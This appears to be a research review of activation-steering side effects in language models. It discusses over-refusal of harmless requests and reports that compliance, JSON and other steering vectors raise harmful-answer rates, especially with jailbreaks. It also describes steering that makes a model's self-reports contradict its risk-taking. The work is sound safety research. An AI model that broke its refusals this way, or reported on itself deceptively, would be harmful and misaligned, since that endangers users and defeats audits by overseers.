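Steering against hallucination had a worse ratio of effectiveness to entanglement. Siu and colleagues found that it was below 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. In four of these, all with Gemma, it was negative because steering made hallucination worse. The most worrying case was Llama-3.1-8B. When steered to stop contradicting the text it was given, it began to answer some harmful requests, became far more openly biased and did worse on moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, which applies the vector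 only to prompts that appear to need it.

The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The ICML version reports extremes of a 19% shift to the left and a 21% shift to the right. The direction could also depend on the method, as two methods for reducing unsupported claims in Llama had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a supplied text.

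Social behaviours were the most fragile, falling by up to 76%, while entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. The knowledge tests in the 2023 papers would therefore have missed most of these changes.

### Vectors for compliance and for output format

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a company might add to a chatbot before releasing it. One makes the model more willing to answer, and the other makes it reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They built both from harmless requests.

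Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 8B and from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. They first made each request directly, then used an automated jailbreak, a program that rewords a request to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

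| | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked directly | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B, asked directly | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, jailbreak | 77.0% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, jailbreak | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 7B, jailbreak | 71.0% | 90.2% | 93.5% |

A vector that discourages refusal in general will probably discourage justified refusals too, so the compliance results are not very surprising. But the harm far outweighed the benefit. In Llama 3, the vector removed the last 2% of needless refusals and raised the rate of harmful answers by 36.5 percentage points.

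The JSON result is harder to explain away, because a file format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues hypothesise that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that steering towards a structured opening makes the usual opening of a refusal less likely. If that's right, a written instruction to use JSON might have a similar effect, and the loss of refusals would be due as much to answering in JSON as to the steering vector.

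### Steering against over-refusal

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering is an obvious way to reduce this over-refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether five steering methods could reduce it without weakening justified refusals.

Unlike the compliance vector, Goyal and Daumé's five steering methods had some protection built in. Four learned from examples that included refusals of truly harmful requests, and the fifth removed any overlap with justified refusal from its steering direction. Goyal and Daumé then tested general ability (fluency, MMLU and school mathematics), safety on harmful requests asked directly, and safety on the same requests with jailbreak text in front.

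These results are for the difference of means, the usual method. The first column of scores is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The other two are safety scores, where 1 is best.

| | Harmless requests answered | Safety, asked directly | Safety, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
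| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A developer who tested only direct requests would probably have approved most of these vectors. Across the 20 combinations of model and method, the safety score on direct requests fell by an average of only 0.01. With jailbreak text, it fell in every combination, by 0.05 to 0.30, with an average drop of 0.16. Steering mostly preserved general ability, though one method badly damaged Qwen's fluency and cut its MMLU score by 0.29. A later version of *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports the same failure under changed conditions for steering to reduce hallucination.

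The unsteered models were already weak against jailbreaks, with three of the four scoring 0.60 or less, and steering made them weaker. The protection in the training examples seems to have extended little beyond requests like those examples.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

These losses would be much less of a problem if someone could calculate them from the vector alone. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that this is largely possible. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to build vectors for nine traits unrelated to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted harmful answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, asked directly and with two simple jailbreak wordings.

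On direct requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points, although the self-awareness vector raised it from 4% to 42% in Qwen2.5-14B. With the jailbreak wordings, the changes ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, just as moving an aircraft's stick the other way reverses its effect.

To explain the differences between vectors, Li and colleagues calculated each model's refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They measured the cosine between this direction and each steering vector. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised the rate of harmful answers, and vectors that pointed along it lowered the rate. With one of the jailbreak wordings, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five models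 and almost none in the smallest. With the other wording and with direct requests, it explained 61% to 98% in all six models.

The vectors' names were a worse guide to their effect on refusals. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more harmful requests, because it happened to point along the refusal direction. It also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

These correlations are strong, but each uses only nine vectors, and the researchers fitted the line to the same vectors it describes. In a stricter test, Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction to see whether the side effect would go away. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the disturbance fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average change with one jailbreak wording fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

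Measuring overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors will do damage than removing it is for preventing that damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, of which theirs is only one, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. The linear account allows for both explanations, because the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could be a good marker for the direction that later layers turn into refusal without being the same direction. In a follow-up paper, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), Li and Kasneci used optimisation to search for the damaging direction and found that removing it restored much more of the lost safety.

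### Losses without overlap

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They steered with random vectors and with interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder, at moderate strengths that left general ability nearly intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MMLU score fell by less than 1%. Without steering, their models answered none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

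At that strength, a random vector made Llama answer a randomly chosen harmful request 4.6% of the time, and made Qwen2.5-7B do so 3.8% of the time. Steering Llama with interpretable features also gave an overall rate of 4.6%. A language model judged the answers, and people agreed with it on 94 of 100 answers it had marked as harmful.

The average does not show how widespread the problem was. Of 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five. The worst broke it on 35. Many of the worst features stood for harmless concepts, such as brand identity or verbs that express possibility. For example, a feature for Portuguese made the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also answer a request it had previously refused.

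A feature that failed on one category of request was not much more likely than any other to fail on a different category. The refusal direction did not explain the failures either, since the 30 most damaging features had an average cosine of 0.027 with it, which is nearly a right angle. Ong and colleagues likewise found that the cosine between two steering vectors poorly predicts side effects, so a low overlap is not evidence that a vector is safe.

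### Why the findings differ

Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of vectors. Li and colleagues' nine vectors vary a good deal in their overlap with refusal, so differences in overlap could explain differences in their effects on safety. Random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost all close to a right angle with any given direction, and the most damaging features were too. When all the vectors have almost no overlap, measuring it can't identify the dangerous ones. Korznikov and colleagues also checked only the worst 30 features, which shows that large losses can occur without overlap but not that overlap is harmless when it does occur.

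The two groups also measured different things. Li and colleagues' main measure is a slope, calculated by subtracting the rate of harmful answers at a strength of −1.5 from the rate at 1.5 and dividing the difference by 3. If a vector disrupts refusal in both directions, raising the rate from 4% to 9% each way, its slope is zero and it appears harmless in the regression. Korznikov and colleagues started from a rate of 0%, which can only rise, so their measure includes every disruption of this kind but can't detect when a vector strengthens refusal.

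The strength of the push may also matter. Korznikov and colleagues used pushes at least half the typical size of an activation. Li and colleagues multiplied the raw difference by at most 1.5, so their pushes may have been much smaller. Under the linear account, a small push in a random direction should hardly affect refusal, because it has hardly any component in the direction that affects refusal. A large push can move the activation outside the region where that account holds and disrupt refusal in some other way.

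Finally, Li and colleagues predicted an average over 100 requests, whereas the claim about poor generalisation concerns individual requests and categories. Both can be true, just as an insurer can predict the number of accidents in a year without knowing who will have them. Ong and colleagues had an even harder task because they tried to predict effects on dozens of behaviours, many of which may lack a single convenient direction like the one for refusal.

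These explanations are inferences from the designs, and nobody has tested both kinds of vector with both measures. If they are right, strong overlap against the refusal direction is a good reason to reject or repair a vector, but low overlap isn't a good reason to approve one.

### Side effects that nobody sees

A pilot who rolls without rudder sees the nose swing within a second, on every roll. An operator who steers a model towards JSON sees valid JSON but not the loss of refusal, which shows only when someone makes a harmful request, and in Goyal and Daumé's experiments often only when the request came with jailbreak text. Flying close to a stall may be a better parallel than adverse yaw, because an aircraft can handle almost normally until it needs more lift than the wing can produce.

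This weakens the case for correction by feedback, at least for safety behaviour. A yaw damper works because its sensor always has something to measure, whereas a linear probe for refusal has little to detect while users ask for recipes. The operator could instead test each vector on harmful requests before using it, much as a manufacturer test-flies a new aircraft near the stall, but the test needs to be large. A vector that broke refusal on five of the 100 JailbreakBench requests would pass a test of ten requests chosen at random 58% of the time, and a test of 50 requests 3% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues' results also give little reason to think that a vector that passes on one category of request would pass on the others.

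## Trials of a second steering vector as the correction

Several groups have steered models with two or more vectors at once, which comes close to testing whether a second vector can correct the first one's side effects as a rudder corrects adverse yaw. In the most similar case, the second vector restored a little under half of what the first had removed. Nobody appears to have measured a side effect, calculated how much of a second vector would cancel it, and then checked whether it did.

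### Less sycophancy without less warmth

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start with a therapy chatbot that should be warm towards patients but not sycophantic (agreeing with them just to please them). Warmth and sycophancy tend to go together, so steering against sycophancy could also make the chatbot cold.

They used Llama 2 7B Chat and built a difference-of-means vector for each trait. Each test question has two answers, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model assigns the higher probability to the sycophantic (or warm) answer. They rescaled the strengths so that −1 and 1 are the ends of the range in which each vector works well, and steered at those two strengths.

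| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Towards warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Against sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, plain vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, decoupled, adding to the activation | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, decoupled, setting the activation | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy reduced it by 39 points but also lowered warmth by 35, so the side effect was nearly as large as the intended change. The plain warmth vector restored only 3.5 of the 35 points, while the decoupled versions restored 15.5 and 16.5. With each of the three vectors, sycophancy rose by 5.5 points, which reversed about a seventh of the original reduction.

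The plain vector did so little mainly because it was weak, like a rudder too small for its aircraft. Used alone, it raised warmth by only 4.5 points. If effects add, cancelling a 35-point loss would require making the vector nearly eight times as strong, far outside the range in which it works.

Weakening the first vector would probably have worked as well as adding the plain warmth vector. If both scores change in proportion to steering strength, using about 86% of the original strength would leave sycophancy at 51.5 and warmth at about 31, slightly better than the 30.0 with that vector added. The decoupled versions beat this estimate by about 11 points, which is evidence that a second vector can help. But this is one pair of traits in one model. The scores are also all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per trait, so the 5.5 points of lost progress on sycophancy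 would be only 11 questions.

Some of the lost warmth may come from the examples used to compute the vectors. For the warmth vector, Ogasawara and colleagues had language models write 1,000 sets of answers, each giving the same advice at five levels of warmth. In 503 of these sets the correct answer contradicted the user, and a model that reviewed them found no answer, however warm, that endorsed the user's mistake. The sycophancy examples came from an older dataset that was not designed to hold warmth constant. If the sycophantic answers in it are also warmer, steering against sycophancy removes some warmth directly. The warmth vector may also partly encode length, because the warmest answer was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of sets.

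### How the decoupling works

Researchers usually measure how far an activation x lies along a steering vector by taking their dot product. When two vectors overlap, each dot product partly measures the other vector's trait. Ogasawara and colleagues instead calculate how much of each vector they would need to build the activation. Their procedure has eight steps, and an operator needs to do the first three only once.

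1. Put the steering vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and find a set of perpendicular vectors of length one, Q, that spans the same space.
2. Write each steering vector in terms of Q, which gives a small square matrix V = QᵀU.
3. Invert V.
4. For each activation x, find its position within that space, q = Qᵀx.
5. Set aside the remainder, r = x − Qq, which steering will leave alone.
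6. Convert the position to trait coordinates, z = V⁻¹q. Each steering vector now has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others.
7. Change the coordinates to the desired values, z′.
8. Convert back to an activation, x′ = r + QVz′.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what the operator does. Let the sycophancy vector be (1, 0) and the warmth vector (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The activation (1.1, 0.4) is 0.8 times the sycophancy vector plus 0.5 times the warmth vector, so its trait coordinates are 0.8 and 0.5. To lower sycophancy to −1 without changing warmth, the operator sets the coordinates to −1 and 0.5, and the activation becomes (−0.7, 0.4).

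Adding −1.8 times the plain sycophancy vector to (1.1, 0.4) also gives (−0.7, 0.4). This holds in general because raising one trait coordinate by some amount is the same as adding that amount of the original vector. The change of coordinates therefore makes no difference if the operator only adds vectors, and it can't explain why the additive version in the table reached 42.0 when the plain vectors reached 30.0. The researchers may have used different strengths for the two versions. An appendix also describes orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, a different operation that would change the push.

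The coordinates do matter when the operator sets them instead of adding to them. Ogasawara and colleagues define +1 on each coordinate as the average of the examples that show the trait and −1 as the average of those that show its opposite. They move every activation to the chosen value, so an activation already at that value doesn't move. With overlapping vectors and ordinary dot products, setting warmth would change a sycophancy value the operator had just set. In the new coordinates, setting one trait leaves the other unchanged, so the operator can set them in either order.

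Although the warmth coordinate stayed at 0.5 in the example, the activation's dot product with the warmth vector fell from 0.98 to −0.10. Whether the model now writes less warmly depends on which of these numbers, if either, its later layers respond to, and calculations at the steering layer cannot determine this.

### Mixed results on other traits

Ogasawara and colleagues also tested traits in pairs, including seeking power, seeking wealth and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. For ten strongly overlapping pairs, with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, this variation averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the decoupled method, a reduction of 45%.

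Much of the improvement seems to come from setting the activation. The vectors for wealth and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) have a cosine of only 0.028, so there is almost nothing to decouple. Yet the variation in wealth-seeking fell from 0.57 to 0.22 when the researchers set the activations with the new coordinates, and to 0.23 without them. For the overlapping pairs, decoupling mostly spreads the interference evenly between the traits. When the researchers set the activations without decoupling, the variation was 0.36 for whichever trait came last and 0.98 for the one that came first.

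They also measured how far an operator could move one trait while holding the other at a limit. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 2, the decoupled method roughly doubled this range. When another model scored written answers on a ten-point scale, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the decoupled method widened the average range from 0.54 to 0.69 when the other trait was held at its lower limit, but narrowed it from 0.62 to 0.38 when that trait was held at its upper limit. An operator would need to test the method in a new model before relying on it there.

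### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

Studies of personality test the geometry more directly. They use the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found that the vectors for these traits vary mostly along three dimensions, which accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among them in each of four models. They steered one trait at a time and checked whether it changed as intended, but did not examine the effects on the other four.

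In a follow-up paper, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared the original vectors with versions adjusted to be exactly perpendicular. They steered Llama-3-8B up and down on each trait, asked it questions from a personality questionnaire, and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5. The table, a small cross-effect matrix, gives the difference in score between steering up and steering down with the perpendicular vectors.

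| Steered trait | Openness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | 3.25 | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 1.88 | −2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | −3.11 | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | −2.00 | −1.11 | 2.56 | 2.89 |

The perpendicular vectors did not give independent control, which would have made every entry off the diagonal close to zero. The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Averaged over the five vectors, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 points with the original vectors to 2.9 with the perpendicular ones. In Ministral-8B it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Steering kept most of its strength, but the text became less fluent. The fluency score for steering extraversion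 upwards dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5.

These figures probably overstate the interference. Differences on this scale can't exceed 4, and many entries are near that limit, so a weaker underlying push might barely change them. The fractions in the results match the number of items the questionnaire has for each steered trait, between 8 and 10. This suggests that the judge scored all five traits from answers to questions about one of them, and a cheerful answer about being sociable could easily sound agreeable and calm. The perpendicular vectors also kept 83% to 94% of the original signal, so they differed little from the vectors they replaced. Feng and colleagues found that steering for nervousness raised carelessness only 18% as much as it raised nervousness, which suggests that side effects between personality traits can be much smaller.

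*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts Bhandari and colleagues' findings with a report that adding vectors works when they are nearly perpendicular. It avoids the problem by building one vector from examples of the desired combination of traits. For the therapy chatbot, this would mean collecting answers that are both warm and frank. Such examples are scarce in the sycophancy and warmth data, where almost no activations are both warm and non-sycophantic.

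### Why separate directions can produce overlapping behaviours

In the linear account, the side effect of a vector v on another behaviour is r·(Wv), where r is the probe and W represents the later layers. This equals the dot product of v with Wᵀr, the direction at the steering layer that influences the behaviour most, so v has to be perpendicular to Wᵀr to avoid the side effect. A vector perpendicular to the behaviour's steering vector can still interfere, because the steering vector and Wᵀr generally point in different directions.

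Suppose the steering vectors for openness and calmness are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the direction that influences calmness most is (0.6, 0.8). The calmness vector raises calmness by 0.8 per unit. The openness vector also raises calmness, by 0.6 per unit, even though it is at right angles to the calmness vector. A vector that leaves calmness unchanged, such as (0.8, −0.6), is not at right angles to the calmness vector.

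Aircraft have the same property. The roll and yaw axes are exactly perpendicular, but ailerons still cause yaw because the forces on the wings couple the two motions. This is an inference from the analogy, but it suggests that operators should measure what each vector does rather than rely on the angles between them.

Kocielnik and colleagues provide some evidence of coupling in later layers. They built vectors from descriptions of people who like risk and from broad personality profiles, and both kinds changed how much appetite for risk the models reported. When they removed the directions of other such vectors, one kind at a time, from a vector before adding it, the vector kept about three-quarters of its effect. When they instead removed those directions from the activations at every layer, it kept only about a third. Vectors that are largely separate when they are added can therefore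 depend on the same processing afterwards. However, removing directions throughout a model may also disrupt its ability to answer a questionnaire at all, which could explain some of the loss.

Behaviours can also be coupled in the text itself. If people and judge models rate warmer answers as more agreeable, no choice of vectors will completely separate the scores for warmth and agreeableness.

### Training each vector with the others in place

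A different approach is to train the second vector under the conditions the first one creates. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They first train a classifier to separate activations for high and low levels of one trait, and use its weights as the steering vector. To train the next vector, they mix ordinary activations with ones already steered by the first vector at randomly chosen strengths. The new classifier then has to find a direction that identifies its own trait however strongly the first vector is applied. They train each later vector on activations that include the effects of all the earlier ones.

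They tested this on Llama-3-8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is and rises as the text becomes less natural.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
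| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Separately trained vectors barely changed the traits and nearly tripled the perplexity. Vectors trained in sequence changed the traits much more and did less damage, although perplexity still rose by 46%. They also overlapped less with one another. Perpendicular vectors achieved little for Bhandari and colleagues, so the improvement may be due less to the lower overlap than to training on activations that earlier vectors had already shifted. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

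This suggests measuring a compensating vector's effects while the first vector is active, just as an engineer would want to know what the rudder does with the ailerons deflected and not only in level flight. The method would also have a fair chance of catching cases like Hewitt's, where two vectors that work separately do something unrelated when added together.

One drawback is that an operator couldn't give every side effect its own correction. Ong and colleagues found between 22 and 32 side effects per vector, and Hoppe and colleagues note that the largest safe strength for each vector falls as more of them become active. Another is that the scores come from what the model wrote about itself in response to a personality questionnaire, as they do in Bhandari and colleagues' work, and may not predict well how it will act. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from descriptions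 of people's traits clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and risk-taking in none of 40.

### Steering reports and actions together or apart

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined vectors, and got the clearest evidence that a second vector can act nearly independently of the first. They took one vector, B, that changed how much risk a model took in simple games, such as deciding how far to inflate a balloon before it might burst. They took another, S, that changed how much risk the model said it liked to take. They then blended the two:

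v = (1 − β)B ± βS

β sets the share of the self-report vector, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the researchers rescaled each blend to the same length. With a plus sign, reports and actions should move together, and with a minus sign they should move apart.

Across four models, reports and actions moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with the plus sign. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall and in at least 69% for each model. A model could be made to describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, which is worrying for anyone who audits models by questioning them. But the second control can push either way without reversing the first, which is roughly what a rudder must do.

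This is still some way from a test of correction. Kocielnik and colleagues chose vectors that strongly affected their own outcome and had little effect on the other, so there was little side effect to cancel. They counted a blend as successful if both outcomes moved in the right direction, even if risk-taking changed much less than it would have with B alone. That must often have happened, because if the two vectors are at right angles, a blend with β at 0.7 contains only 39% of a full-strength B. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of opposite movement from 66% to 87% but weakened the effect on actions.

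Side effects did interfere where they occurred. The more B raised self-reported risk along with actual risk, the less often the combination with the minus sign could separate the two. Removing the geometric overlap between the vectors beforehand hardly changed the success rates. This agrees with the personality results and again suggests that the coupling arises after the vectors enter the model.

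### Measuring the side effect before cancelling it

The closest attempt to base a correction on measured effects is an older method by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, let it write short texts, and used a sparse autoencoder to record how much each of 16,384 features changed. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts these changes from the vector:

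ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, M is a matrix of fitted weights, and b is the change that occurs whichever vector is used. b can be large. When they steered with a feature that represents months, the largest effect was on a frequently active feature with no clear meaning, and was more than three times the next largest.

To steer towards a chosen feature, Chalnev and colleagues take the direction that M associates with it and subtract the direction that M associates with b. The subtracted direction is a compensating vector based on measured effects. On nine topics, such as weddings and London, the method averaged 0.36 for combined relevance and coherence, compared with 0.22 for a difference of means, and it scored higher on seven of the nine.

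This correction is only a partial counterpart of the rudder, because it is the same for every topic and the researchers fixed its size in advance instead of solving for it. The score covers only the topic and coherence of the text, so it would not detect most side effects on manner or attitude. Chalnev and colleagues also tried inverting M, which is much closer to solving the cancelling equations. This worked less well, probably because inversion magnifies measurement errors when vectors have similar effects.

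*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a known side effect, a loss of refusals, but it reshapes the original vector, so the method is more like a redesigned aileron than a rudder.

No study found so far goes through the full sequence of measuring a named side effect on one set of prompts, choosing a compensating vector, solving for both strengths, and measuring everything again on new prompts. Such a study would also need to compare the result with weakening the first vector, since weakening it alone would have matched the plain warmth vector.

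Bhandari and colleagues' table supports a testable prediction. Suppose an operator wants the openness vector's full 2.9-point effect without the 3-point fall in neuroticism. According to the two-vector calculation, the operator would need 1.8 times the usual amount of the openness vector and 1.6 times that of the neuroticism vector. If the effects add, this would also shrink the side effect on agreeableness from +2.7 to −0.3 and the one on conscientiousness from +1.9 to −0.7, while extraversion would still rise by 2.7. But the effects are unlikely to add so neatly when scores are this close to the ends of a five-point scale. The combined vector would also be about 2.4 times as long as the original, and the model's text was already less fluent at normal steering strength.

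## Trials of gentler interventions and of feedback

A compensating vector makes the total push on the model larger, and large pushes ruin its text. Some researchers have instead redesigned the original push to do less damage, as differential ailerons reduce adverse yaw. Others measure the model as it runs and adjust the push, as a yaw damper adjusts the rudder. Both approaches can preserve more of a model's general ability than standard steering does, but few of the tests measure manner or attitude, where many side effects occur.

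### Avoiding the directions that ordinary text uses

The usual recipe moves every activation straight along the steering vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that reaches the same point along the steered direction by a less disruptive route. The new activation x must have the same length as the old activation h, and its cosine with the steered direction must equal a value the operator chooses. Many activations meet both requirements, and COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

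(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

To build the matrix Σ, the researchers run ordinary text through the model and average the products of each activation's numbers with one another. The whole expression then equals the average of (g·(x − h))² over those activations g, so it is larger the more the push lies along directions in which those activations tend to be large. Ideally Σ would be built from a list of every feature the model represents, but nobody has such a list.

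A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the straight push isn't always best. Suppose ordinary activations typically measure 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two are unrelated. Σ then weights squared movement by 9 along the first axis and by 1 along the second. The operator wants to move one unit along the steered direction, (0.6, 0.8).

| Push | Movement along the steered direction | Damage |
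|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80), the straight push | 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 1.00 | 9 × 0.60² + 0.80² = 3.88 |
| (0.10, 1.18), the least damaging push | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 1.18 = 1.00 | 9 × 0.10² + 1.18² = 1.48 |

The second push is 18% longer but does less than half the damage, because it mostly avoids the busy first axis. The example ignores the rule about length, because in two dimensions only two activations could have both the required length and the required cosine. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so many activations meet both requirements. COAST starts where a straight rotation towards the steered direction would end, then moves in small steps that reduce the damage while keeping the length and cosine fixed. This slows the model by 0.9% to 4%.

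Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by using it to make four models answer harmful requests, and checked general ability with 100 questions from each of six standard tests. When plain addition made Gemma-2-9B answer 30% to 40% of the harmful requests, the model's performance on the standard tests dropped by 10% to 20%. At the same rate of harmful answers, accuracy on those tests was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition.

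Most of this gain seems to come from keeping the length fixed. Accounting for Σ, as the mathematics recommends, made little practical difference. The researchers also tested the straight rotation, which keeps the length but ignores Σ. Averaged over a range of steering strengths, its results differed from COAST's by at most 2.1 percentage points in harmful answers and about 0.3 in accuracy. COAST did better on both measures in two models and worse on both in Qwen2.5-14B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST's steps were sometimes too large to find the best point.

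They also found that their damage measure closely tracked the loss of ability. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But the data points came from two methods, each run at different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage measure and reduces accuracy, so the length of the push alone might have correlated almost as well. A more convincing test would compare different pushes that steer equally strongly.

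Σ might also give too little weight to directions that matter but that ordinary text seldom uses. General text contains few harmful requests, for example, so a push that disrupts refusal might incur only a small penalty. In the linear account, a side effect depends on the direction that influences the off-target behaviour, however often text uses that direction. COAST lets the operator give some features extra weight, so the operator could add to Σ the directions that influence behaviours worth protecting. This use of COAST is inferred from the linear account, and testing it would require a cross-effect matrix as well as capability tests.

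### Steering only when a condition is met

Another way to reduce side effects is to steer less often. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the best-known method, conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors. One represents the behaviour to add, and the other represents the context in which to add it, such as a harmful request. CAST adds the behaviour vector only when the cosine similarity between the current activation and the context vector exceeds a threshold.

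Newer methods make this switch more gradual or more selective. *GAPS* (2026) mentions several that use a probe to set the strength of the push, and proposes making that decision separately for each number in the activation at every token the model produces. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the push when a prompt is unlike the examples that produced the steering vector, and turns it off for the least familiar prompts. This could help when side effects differ between types of prompt, because the operator would at least not steer where nobody had measured anything.

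*AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the push itself. Its purpose is to strengthen refusal of harmful requests without affecting benign ones. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it multiplies the activation h by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix maps the activations of benign prompts to almost zero. For example, suppose benign prompts produce activations such as (2, 0) and (3, 0), while a harmful request produces (2, 1). A matrix that multiplies the refusal vector by the second number would leave the benign activations unchanged and push the harmful one towards refusal.

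The null space of benign prompts' activations is the set of directions those prompts do not use. *AlphaSteer* finds it from a matrix that has the same form as COAST's Σ, up to a constant factor. COAST avoids pushing along busy directions, whereas *AlphaSteer* ignores them when it decides how hard to push. The push in *AlphaSteer* can point in any direction. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the null-space approach to models that also accept images.

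The protection covers only the directions that the sampled benign prompts use, so the model may refuse a new harmless prompt that uses a different one. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 400 harmful requests that models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For every request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused the alarming words. A precise correction should make the model refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

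Canesse and colleagues steered four of the models, one from each developer, with CAST, *AlphaSteer*, an unconditional refusal vector, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength to how harmful a request seems. Even where steering worked well on the harmful variants, models could refuse many of the harmless prompts. This could happen with little change in their MMLU scores, so a test of general knowledge would not have detected it.

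Conditions also don't reduce side effects on the prompts that meet them. They suit refusal, because a model rarely needs to refuse. But an operator who wants every answer to be brief would have to apply the vector to every prompt, with all its side effects. Using a condition is like keeping an aircraft's stick centered when no roll is needed, which doesn't reduce the adverse yaw when the aircraft does roll.

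### Training a model to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects* (June 2024) changes the model instead of the steering, which is closer to enlarging an aircraft's tail fin than to redesigning its ailerons. It describes training a model while adding random steering vectors to its activations, at strengths that vary randomly between a negative and a positive limit. The training penalises any difference, measured by KL divergence, between the model's next-token probabilities under steering and those of the original model without steering. Some batches have no steering, which helps the model keep its ordinary abilities.

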